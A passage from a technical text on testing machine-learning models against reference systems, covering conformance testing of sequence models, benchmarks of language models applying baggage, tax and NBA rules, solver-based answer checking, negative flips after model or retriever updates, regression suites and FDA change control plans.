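|---|---|
| 4 | 19 |
| 14 | 20,479 |
| 24 | About 21 million |
| 54 | About 2.3 × 10^16 |

At a million tests a second, the last suite would take about 700 years.

### Counting a network's states

A neural network rarely meets the condition in any useful way. A recurrent network that stores 16 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2^256 states, or about 10^77. This limit is valid, but the resulting test suite would be too large to run. A transformer has no fixed-size memory, because it can look back at every earlier symbol. Its context window limits the number of possible histories, but that number is also far too large.

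The W-method needs an upper limit on the number of states in the particular trained model being tested. Theory about what transformers can represent doesn't provide this limit. For example, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that transformers can simulate any automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it, but this doesn't limit the number of states in a particular model. Using the size of an extracted automaton as the limit would be circular, since the tester doesn't yet know whether that automaton describes the model correctly.

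Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a more plausible condition, that every state of the tested system is at most k symbols away from a state that some string in C reaches. They prove that W-method suites also work under this condition. For "no 000" with k = 10, the same 20,479 strings cover models with up to about 5,000 states instead of 14.

Their condition suits ordinary software, where a bug often adds states close to the intended ones. It suits a transformer less well if the transformer makes errors only on inputs above a certain length, as in the parity experiment, because a short test can't reach the states where it fails. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muskardin and Pill use conformance tests to look for counterexamples while learning an automaton. Any disagreement the tests find is real whether or not the condition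 holds, but finding none proves that the automaton matches the network only if the condition holds.

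## Written rules applied by a language model

An airline can write its baggage fee rules as code, which always returns the same fee for the same facts. It can also give the written rules to a language model and let customers describe their trips in their own words. The code is the reference system, and the language model is the replacement model. The sequence models in the previous section had to infer their rules from examples, but a language model receives the rules as text along with the question.

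This setting makes testing easier because the code can calculate the right answer for any input. For example, a tester can invent a passenger with three bags, describe the passenger to the model in a paragraph, and compare the model's total with the code's.

### Baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on 95 real rules for American Airlines' baggage fees, US income tax, and National Basketball Association (NBA) contracts and trades. For baggage and tax, the researchers turned the rules into scripts, generated 300 random passengers and 300 random taxpayers, and ran the scripts to get the correct answers. The NBA rules were too varied for this, so people who knew the rules wrote another 216 problems by hand. Harder problems had more bags, tax forms or teams.

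The table shows how often two of the models got the final answer right without first seeing a worked example. Both date from 2024.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Baggage, o1-preview | 54% | 37% | 21% |
| NBA, GPT-4o | 40% | 26% | 24% |
| NBA, o1-preview | 44% | 47% | 24% |
| Tax, GPT-4o | 42% | 7% | 0% |
| Tax, o1-preview | 72% | 28% | 19% |

The models got most individual steps right. On the medium tax problems, GPT-4o used about 96% of the relevant rules and applied about 95% of those correctly, but only 7% of its final answers were right. Small error rates add up quickly in a long calculation. If each of 30 steps independently has a 91% chance of being right, the whole calculation is right about 6% of the time.

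The models' most common error was failing to apply rules that cover only some cases. For example, a bag that is too heavy and too large should incur only the higher of the two fees, but one model charged both, $200 plus $30. Models also confused similar rules, such as the NBA salary exceptions for teams above and below the salary cap, and made arithmetic mistakes. One gave 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. Having the models write Python code for the calculations helped considerably but did not remove all the errors.

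### Current models and faulty references

Models have improved a lot since then. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, gave the same 300 tax problems to three of the smaller models available in late 2026. GPT-6 Luna matched the reference on 241 problems (80%), Claude Haiku 5.5 on 209 (70%) and Gemma 4 31B on 195 (65%), whereas o1-preview had averaged about 40%.

Some of the remaining disagreements came from an error in the reference script. Taxpayers are supposed to enter zero on the tax form if their credits exceed their tax, but the script kept the negative number. In one case it subtracted $8,192 in credits from $7,102 in tax, kept the result of −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting the script changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and raised the three scores to 261, 224 and 220. About a third of Luna's answers that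 had been marked wrong were correct.

The baggage rules don't specify which of a passenger's bags should get the free allowances, and in one case the choice changes the total from $1,019 to $949. The script picks the cheaper option, but the written rules don't require it. A tester should either add a rule that settles the choice or accept both totals.

The code that compares the answers also needs testing. Xiao and Cai found that the scoring program for another tax test deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Fixing both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

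Current models still make many mistakes when they have to gather the facts themselves. DAPLab's *TaxLab* uses 3,142 coded rules to produce correct returns for 55 invented taxpayers. Each tested model gets only some of the facts and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for the rest. Of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got all the key fields on a return right, in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on the final outcome, at 81.8%.

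*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on cases whose facts were scattered over several files. The best model averaged 55% across six subjects. The top score was about 86% on tax but only 26% on rules for running a database. Giving the models the relevant rules in an organized form raised the best average only to 60%, so most of the difficulty was in applying the rules to the scattered facts.

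PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* takes its reference answers from software that calculates taxes and benefits for sampled households. PolicyEngine warns that these answers are "not administrative truth", so an agency might decide a case differently. The tested models aren't given the rules, so a wrong answer may only mean that a model failed to recall them. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* covers US food assistance, including matters that code can't resolve, such as contesting a denial. Vals AI reports pass rates of about 60% for questions about preparing to apply and about renewing benefits.

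### Building tests from a rule

Random passengers are mostly ordinary passengers, so a random test set can miss unusual combinations of facts. A tester can find these combinations by working through the rules. Take a simplified fee rule:

*A bag over 50 pounds costs $100 extra. First-class passengers do not pay this on domestic flights. Passengers traveling on military orders never pay it.*

The rule has three yes-or-no conditions and one threshold. A decision table lists all eight combinations of the conditions, and testing each combination on both sides of the threshold gives 16 cases. If the scale measures tenths of a pound, the two weights to test are 50.0 and 50.1 pounds.

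| First class | International | Military orders | Fee at 50.0 lb | Fee at 50.1 lb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | $0 | $100 |
| No | No | Yes | $0 | $0 |
| No | Yes | No | $0 | $100 |
| No | Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 |
| Yes | No | No | $0 | $0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | $0 | $0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | $0 | $100 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 |

The 50.0-pound cases catch a model that treats "over 50" as "50 or more", and the 50.1-pound cases catch one that rounds the weight down. The last row is the hardest to reach by chance. Suppose 5% of passengers fly first class, 20% fly internationally and 1% travel on military orders, all independently, and weights are spread evenly from 10.0 to 79.9 pounds. A first-class international passenger on military orders with a 50.1-pound bag would appear about once in seven million random cases, so 10,000 random tests would have about a 0.14% chance of including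 one.

A model could easily get this case wrong by ruling out the first-class exemption, which doesn't apply to international flights, and failing to apply the military one. Even if it made that mistake at every weight over 50 pounds, a set of 10,000 random tests would have about a 65% chance of missing it.

Ordinary code usually treats all weights above a threshold alike, so testing next to the threshold is often enough. A language model might be right at 50.1 pounds and wrong at 63, so the tester should also include some weights farther from the threshold. Adding test weights of 20 and 65 pounds doubles the number of cases to 32.

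Larger rule sets have too many combinations to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values for any two conditions. Those tests can miss errors that occur only when three conditions combine. In the baggage example, four of the eight rows can cover every pair and still leave out the last row.

Code that implements the rules can also record which rules each test uses. DAPLab used this to confirm that its 55 cases cover all 63 tax issues in its rule set, though a case can use a rule without testing both sides of its threshold. Because the cases were chosen deliberately, their results can't be used to estimate how often the model will be wrong in service.

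### The same facts in different words

Code receives the weight as a number, but a customer might give it in kilograms, mention it halfway through a complaint or leave it out. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tests how much wording matters by using a language model to write six new versions of every *RuleArena* problem: a longer one, a paraphrase, one with distracting details, one with misleading context, one that sounds cheerful and one that sounds frustrated.

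On the baggage problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 38% to 27%. With a worked example in the prompt, accuracy fell from 37% to 17%. A language model also checked whether the new versions kept the original meaning, so some of the drop could come from changes in meaning that it missed.

Answers can also change when the wording stays the same. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports three runs of six models on 91 tax cases, counting an answer as right if it was within 10% of the correct amount. GPT-5.2 averaged 29.7% correct, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 91.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Its individual answers may still have flipped, as they did in the compressed models.

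Each row of a decision table therefore becomes a family of tests. With the original wording, six new versions and three runs of each, the 16 baggage cases become 336 tests. Tests in the same family share the same facts, so they are not independent samples. A strict tester would pass a case only if all 21 of its answers are right. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would pass about 81% of cases.

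The tester should also include cases with a necessary fact missing. If a weight is missing, for example, code stops or reports an error, but a language model may fill in a guess when it should request the weight.

### Letting code apply the rules

An airline that already has working fee code can keep it and use the language model only to extract the facts. The model turns the customer's message into a short form (weight 50.1, first class, international, military orders), and the code calculates the fee. If the facts are right, the fee is the same one the old system would have charged. The code handles every calculation, unlike the stored exceptions in the collision-avoidance system, which corrected the network only where it was wrong.

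Nair and colleagues built a system of this kind without using the existing code. A language model first translated each set of written rules into a logic program. For each problem, another model extracted the facts and a solver applied the rules. On baggage fees, the three larger models scored between 94% and 100% with the solver, but at most 38% when they applied the rules themselves. Rewording the problems lowered the scores with the solver by at most three percentage points.

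The system scored 31% on tax with all four models tested. Changing the model that extracted the facts made no difference, so the errors probably came mostly from the translated rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. The missing zero in *RuleArena*'s script affects only 27 answers, so it could account for at most nine percentage points. The system also had no clear advantage in judging whether workplace conduct broke company policy, because in that task the model has to make the main judgment while extracting the facts.

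Translating written rules into code, then checking the code against an existing system, can give much more accurate results than having a language model apply the rules directly. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had GPT-6 calculate tax returns directly, and it got 38% completely right, or 66% with web search. They then had it translate the tax forms into code, with a separate function for each line. The first version got 95% of returns right. The researchers compared every line with returns from an existing tax program and had GPT-6 rewrite the functions that disagreed. The repaired code got 100% right on returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which were written by accountants and not used in the repairs.

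The scores without code are all multiples of 2% and those with code are all multiples of 2.5%, so the two groups probably cover different numbers of returns. The difference in scores is still large. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns. A system that made no errors on 51 random returns could still have an error rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, also combined a language model with a solver. They used real tax penalties to estimate the cost of the system's errors, which was well below real-world averages. For public benefits, the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports that language models translate policies into code more accurately when the logic is simple and the prompts are detailed, and that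 people still need to review the code.

### Checking answers with a solver

Alternatively, the language model can answer first, and a solver can then check the answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this. The customer uploads a document, and the service extracts formal rules and a list of variables from it. When the language model answers a question, other models translate the question and answer into logical statements. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the format of these statements as SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers.

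Suppose the model tells the first-class passenger on military orders to pay $100. The translated facts include "military orders = true", and the translated answer is "fee = 100". The solver finds that no values satisfy the rules, the facts and this answer together, so the answer is wrong. To confirm an answer of $0, the solver checks that no other fee is consistent with the rules and facts. If the passenger never mentioned military orders, both fees may be possible, and the correct fee depends on that missing fact.

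AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". The guarantees apply to the logical statements, but not to the translation of the customer's words into those statements. If a customer writes "I used to travel on military orders" and the translation records "military orders = true", the solver will correctly prove from that record that the fee is $0, although the passenger should pay $100. If the model that wrote the answer misread the sentence in the same way, the wrong answer will pass the check.

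The service gives each translation a confidence score and, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, returns "ambiguous" instead of a verdict if the score is below a threshold. This can catch doubtful translations but not wrong ones with high scores. A translation can also leave out something that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note. The service might approve the request if the rules have no variable for whether the note is real. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block wrong answers.

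The translation of the rules is easier to check than the translation of the facts. The decision table supplies test cases, and AWS lets customers save tests and rerun them whenever the rules change. If the old fee code still exists, an engineer can also use an SMT solver to look for any combination of facts for which the code and the translated rules give different fees. For a rule as small as the baggage example, the solver can prove that no such combination exists.

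No such proof is possible for the extracted facts, because a customer's message has no formal definition to compare them with. A tester can write messages that express known facts and measure how often the model recovers them, but this only provides evidence from a sample. Once the system is in use, the airline can ask customers to confirm the extracted facts before the code calculates the fee.

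## Models and search systems updated in service

Companies often replace the models in products that people are already using. The new version usually scores higher on average but can fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. The old version is the standard only on inputs it got right, because the update is meant to correct its mistakes.

### Negative flips

Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 850. If 60 questions went from right to wrong, the update caused 60 negative flips. It also fixed 110 questions, because 800 − 60 + 110 = 850. Given only the two accuracies, the number of negative flips could be anywhere from 0 to 150.

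Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by the number of all questions, which gives 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 7.5%. The two figures differ more when the old model got fewer questions right.

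Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected from two unrelated models. If the new model's 150 errors fell at random, 80% of them, or 120, would be on questions the old model got right. The update in the example caused 60 flips, half that number.

### Measurements since 2020

Yan and colleagues retrained an image classifier with the same design and data but a different random starting point. Its accuracy was almost unchanged, but 6.44% of test images went from being classified correctly to being classified incorrectly. The same happened to about 3% of images even when a far more accurate network replaced AlexNet, a design from 2012.

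Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in text classifiers built on BERT. Changing only the random seed for the final stage of training caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items in four tasks. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured negative flips after updates to small language models that they had trained further for particular tasks. The table shows some results from the three studies. Its last column shows the flips divided by the old model's accuracy.

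| Update | Task | Accuracy | Flips, share of all items | Flips, share of old right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | Photographs | 69.8% → 69.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Photographs | 69.8% → 74.2% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| BERT, new seed | Sentence inference | 83.8% → 83.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| BERT to larger BERT | Duplicate questions | 90.8% → 91.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
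| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Physical common sense | 74.9% → 74.8% | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School mathematics | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Sentence completion | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

On school mathematics, Llama 2 was clearly the better model but lost more than a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved.

Echterhoff and colleagues also report flip rates above 60%. These rates apparently come from summarizing conversations, where they count any fall in a word-overlap score as a flip. Two summaries rarely get the same score, so two equally good models would show a "flip" on about half the conversations. These rates are therefore not comparable with the figures in the table, which go up to 12% of all items.

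Developers who use a model through a provider's API may have no choice about updating. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released in 2022 and 2023, on detecting toxic comments. They used four prompts and two sets of comments, and treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 resulting combinations. Counting only updates from one model to the next one released, it fell in 16 of 32.

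The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. On one set of comments, a switch between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt, but raised it by about 4 points when two worked examples were added to the prompt. Comparing models with a single prompt can therefore mislead, and a team may need to try its older prompts again after an update.

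Compressed models mostly change answers that the original model was unsure about. The flips that Ma and colleagues found were less predictable. In 63.8% of them, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so a warning triggered by low confidence would have missed them.

### Predicting which answers will break

If a company could tell which requests the new model was likely to get wrong, it could send those to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming problems. They also tested the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case.

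Sheng and Lu's simplest signal is the new model's confidence in its answer. Other signals compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Sheng and Lu score each signal by the probability that it ranks a random flip as riskier than a random item that did not flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

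On a broad multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 when the researchers counted only questions that the old model had answered correctly. Without that filter, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. A company can't apply the filter in service because it doesn't know the right answers. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those to the old model doesn't help.

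Likelihood drift and a related measure added the most information on programming and harder mathematics. A program can look fluent and still fail its tests, so confidence is less reliable there. The best signal also depended on the update, and combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. For an update of Google's Gemma, choosing those requests by likelihood drift or a similar signal caught 29.4% of the flips on a programming test, while choosing them by confidence caught none. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, but that is only about three of the test's 164 problems, and the researchers picked the signal after seeing the results. In two other examples, the fallback caught flips but gave no clear net gain, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have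 answered correctly.

The company would also have to keep the old model running. Signals that compare versions need both models' probabilities, which providers of hosted models don't usually expose in full.

### Replacing keyword search

Many products search a collection of documents and give the best passages to a language model. BM25 has for decades been a standard formula for ranking passages. It gives higher scores to passages that contain the words in the query, especially rare words. Learned retrievers can also match passages that express the same idea in different words. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25 with three learned retrievers (BGE, E5 and SPLADE) on three public collections of questions.

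A search succeeds if at least one passage that human judges marked as relevant appears in the top k results. With k = 10, BM25 succeeded on 1,600 of 3,452 questions that people had typed into Google, and E5 succeeded on 2,959. E5 fixed 1,422 of BM25's failures but lost 63 of its successes. All three retrievers beat BM25 on every collection and at every k tested, but they caused negative flips every time. The table shows the share of BM25's successes that they lost.

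| Collection | Top result only | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 28.6–37.5% | 3.9–6.1% | 1.6–2.3% |
| Questions that need several facts | 8.6–10.2% | 1.9–2.4% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Financial questions | 18.0–23.0% | 9.2–12.4% | 2.4–5.8% |

A product that shows only one result could therefore lose more than a third of its working searches even though the new retriever finds far more relevant passages overall. Counting a search as successful when it finds just one relevant passage also hides losses, because questions that need several facts may require more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to be in the top 10, the flip rate on that collection rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3%.

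They also adjusted BM25's settings to see how much any small change would disturb the results. On the Google questions, the adjusted versions lost 20 to 23 of the 1,600 successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the learned retrievers.

A team can reduce the losses by combining the old and new rankings. One method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage a score of

Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

where the sum runs over the two rankings, and keeps the ten passages with the highest scores. On the Google questions, combining BGE with BM25 cut the negative flips from 97 to 23. It also cut the number of fixed searches from 1,274 to 896, so the team would give up 378 improvements to save 74 old successes. On the questions that need several facts, the same method cut the flips from 143 to 24 and increased the net gain. Passing on both top-10 lists eliminates these flips entirely but can double the amount of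 text that the language model has to read.

Losing a passage does not always make the answer worse. Irankhah and Arif gave the passages to a language model with 7 billion parameters and checked its answers for all 424 flips on the questions that need several facts. The model was already wrong with BM25's passages in 345 cases. It was right in the other 79, and the new passages led to a wrong answer in 76 of those. A better language model might have had more right answers to lose. Some flips may also be false, because the judges did not assess every passage in the collection.

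### Building a regression suite

A team can run a regression suite to find such losses before an update reaches users. Except for the component under test, the team has to freeze everything that could affect the result: the test cases, the prompts, the documents supplied with them, the settings and the code that grades the answers. If the retriever and the language model changed together, the team could not tell which one caused a failure.

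One failed test usually means a bug in ordinary software, but an updated language model nearly always gets some inputs wrong that the old one got right (negative flips). A team that required every test to pass would therefore rarely release anything. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure, because the average can hide a serious loss on one kind of input. Ma and colleagues recommend dividing the test suite into slices of similar inputs and setting a threshold for each. In their tests on GitHub discussions, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set but 90% of the negative flips. Toxicity aimed at somebody's code accounted for 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the flips among them.

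For software in regulated fields such as clinical research, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends separate tests for each kind of risk, such as factual errors, privacy leaks and advice outside the product's scope.

A suite should also include format contracts, which are rules about the form of an answer that code can check. A contract might require a reply to be valid JSON (a standard data format) with a field called "total". A correct answer that starts with a friendly sentence can crash the program that reads it.

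Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose writing such contracts for each type of risk and blocking an update that breaks one. They cite a 2023 case in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. They tried the approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts that asked for login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each one three to five times.

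The login and database functions stayed stable, but the structured output varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra fields, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some models added explanations after instructions to return only code. However, one database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

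The trial was small and manual, and the researchers did not measure flip rates. Some comparisons were between small and large models, which differ more than successive versions of one model. A few runs per prompt can also miss intermittent faults. For example, a model that breaks a format rule 5% of the time would pass five runs in a row 77% of the time. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes about 60 clean runs, by the earlier zero-failure calculation.

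Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. One of their examples requires a pass rate above 95%. On a suite of 100 cases, a model with a true pass rate of 96% would fail about 37% of the time. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more real regressions through. A suite also can't detect problems in behavior it doesn't cover, and companies have released faulty updates that passed their tests.

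### How small a regression a suite can detect

When both models answer the same questions, only the questions whose result changed affect the comparison. McNemar's test, which Irankhah and Arif used to compare two retrievers, calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if each change were a fair coin toss between better and worse. In the opening example, 170 questions changed, 60 for the worse and 110 for the better. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 5,000 tries, so the new model is almost certainly better on average. Somebody still has to read the 60 losses to decide whether they are acceptable.

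If a share c of n questions changes, a test at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy of

2.8 × √(c / n)

The table applies this with c = 10%. The third column shows the result if each model answers a different random set of questions and gets about 85% of them right. The last column applies the earlier 3/n rule to negative flips. All these figures assume that the questions are a random sample of real use.

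| Questions | Detectable change, same questions | Detectable change, different questions | Flip rate likely to show at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 14.1 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.5 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

A team with 1,000 questions in ten equal slices can detect an overall drop of about 3 percentage points, but a drop within a single slice has to be about 9 points to be detected. In a slice of ten questions, six answers would have to change from right to wrong, with none changing from wrong to right, for the drop to be statistically significant.

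Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 unchanged slices at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A correction such as Holm's method reduces this chance by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests, but it also makes real regressions harder to detect.

### Answers that change between runs

The same language model can give different answers to the same question. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token. Answers can still vary, for example when a server groups requests differently and the resulting small rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

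Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and a tester runs it twice and labels the runs "old" and "new". The chance of an apparent negative flip, where the old answer is right and the new one is wrong, is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A suite of 1,000 such questions would show about 90 negative flips and about 90 fixes, even though the model had not changed.

The tester can measure this background by running the old model twice. As with compressed models, only flips beyond the background are evidence of a change.

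Finding out which individual questions a model got worse at takes many more runs. A tester needs about 32 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate on one question from 90% to 60%. That is practical for a few critical cases, but 1,000 questions would take 64,000 runs. Sheng and Lu describe work by Cacioli (2026), who uses repeated sampling to separate reliable changes from noise and argues that this is better than counting flips from single runs. Sheng and Lu ran each model once, at temperature zero.

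If the goal is to measure the average change, new questions are usually more useful than repeated runs. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

(B + W/k) / n

where B measures how much the effect of the update differs from question to question and W measures the variation between runs. Doubling the number of questions halves the whole expression, but doubling the number of runs reduces only the second term.

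### Choosing which tests to run first

A coding agent may take many steps to fix one bug, so a team testing one may want to start with the tests most likely to reveal a regression. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ordering tests this way and evaluates it on an agent that repairs open-source software, using 500 real bug reports.

The method first divides the bug reports into slices based on the old version's records, such as how the agent moved between exploring the code, editing it and running tests. A search program tries many groupings and favors slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. After an update, the method runs one to four bug reports from each slice. It uses the change in failures and the share of the slice it has run to predict which slices got worse, and puts those at the top of the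 list.

In one test, the researchers replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus. The agent then fixed 384 of the 500 bugs, up from 357, but did worse on 7 of the 52 slices. Prompt changes mattered just as much. With another model, a revision that mainly changed the instructions for submitting a finished repair lowered the success rate from 56.4% to 50.6%, with worse results on 28 of 52 slices.

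Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how early the worsened slices appeared. For the Claude update, random order scored 0.41, while CASPER scored 0.47 after running one bug report per slice and 0.60 after running four. The larger improvement required 208 runs (four reports from each of 52 slices), or 42% of the full suite. Both CASPER scores are for the best of 12 variants, which the researchers identified after seeing the results.

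The slices contained about ten bug reports on average, and the researchers counted a slice as worse if it had even one additional failure. Some of the seven may reflect variation between runs, since an agent can succeed on a difficult bug in one attempt and fail in the next.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, or run a compressed copy to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting these changes as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

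The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the API many times and collects the answers. For an open model, the tester also runs the published weights to get a second set. For a closed model, the second set can be answers saved from the same API at an earlier date. A similarity function k compares two answers, for instance by counting the positions at which their characters match. The gap between the sets is

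average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are answers from one set and y and y′ are answers from the other. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the gap is close to zero.

To find out how large a gap can arise by chance, the tester mixes both models' answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two new sets, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the models differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced different distributions from the published weights.

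A small test can miss a real difference between models, and a difference it does find may not mean that the answers got worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text have difficulty detecting subtle changes, such as quantization or the substitution of another model for only some requests. If the API reveals token probabilities, a tester can detect changes much more cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token at a time and test whether its average log probability has shifted. Their method could detect a change as small as one step of additional training.

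### Training a model to keep its old answers

Developers who control the training can try to prevent flips. One way is ordinary distillation with the old model as the teacher, but this also passes on some of the old mistakes. Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation, which gives more weight to examples that the old model got right. It adds the following penalty to the usual training objective:

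Σ (α + β · r) · distance(new scores, old scores)

where r is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if not. The method worked best with α = 1 and β = 5. When the researchers set α to 0 and β to 1, so that the new model matched the old one only on correct examples, flips fell by much less. The table shows their results for retraining the same image classifier.

| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flips |
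|---|---|---|
| No special training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, which cancels out some of the random differences between them. It had the fewest flips and the lowest error rate, but it needs about 16 times as many parameters, and the old model also has to be an ensemble.

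Focal distillation sacrifices more accuracy when the new model is much better than the old one. In another test, the new model was larger and trained on more data than the old one. Without special training, it had an error rate of 23.8% and negative flips on 3.6% of images. Focal distillation cut the flips to 2.4% but raised the error rate to 27.9%.

For text classifiers, Xie and colleagues found that distillation reduced negative flips by 31% on average when the new model had the same design as the old one and by 36% when it was larger. Ensembles of five models reduced them by 56% and 21%, respectively. Average accuracy rose slightly with both methods.

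Echterhoff and colleagues apply the idea to language models by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the adapted model already predicts the correct next token during training, it learns from the new model; otherwise, it learns from the old one. They want it to follow the old model even when both the old and new models are wrong, because users may have learned to work around the old model's mistakes.

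For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut negative flips on a sentence-completion test from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Some of that gain may come from the additional training. When the old model was very weak, the method lowered accuracy without much reducing flips. For an update from Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points and flips barely changed. Training requires both models in memory at once, but the finished model needs no more computing resources to run than one with an ordinary adapter.

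### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get future updates approved in advance through predetermined change control plans. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance in December 2024 for devices that use AI. Without a plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

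A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining a model on images from a new type of scanner. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The manufacturer can then release an update without another review if the plan describes it and it passes the tests. A version that fails can't be released under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new review.

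Suppose a plan for software that detects strokes requires each new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a separate set of scans. If the old version found 94 of 100 strokes and the new one finds 95, the update passes, even if the new version misses four strokes that the old one found. A manufacturer could prevent this by adding a limit on such negative flips to the plan.

A fixed minimum does protect against small changes adding up over successive releases, which is the weakness of ε-equivalence described earlier. The plan would not allow a version that scored below 92%, however small the latest change was.

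## Two releases whose tests missed the change

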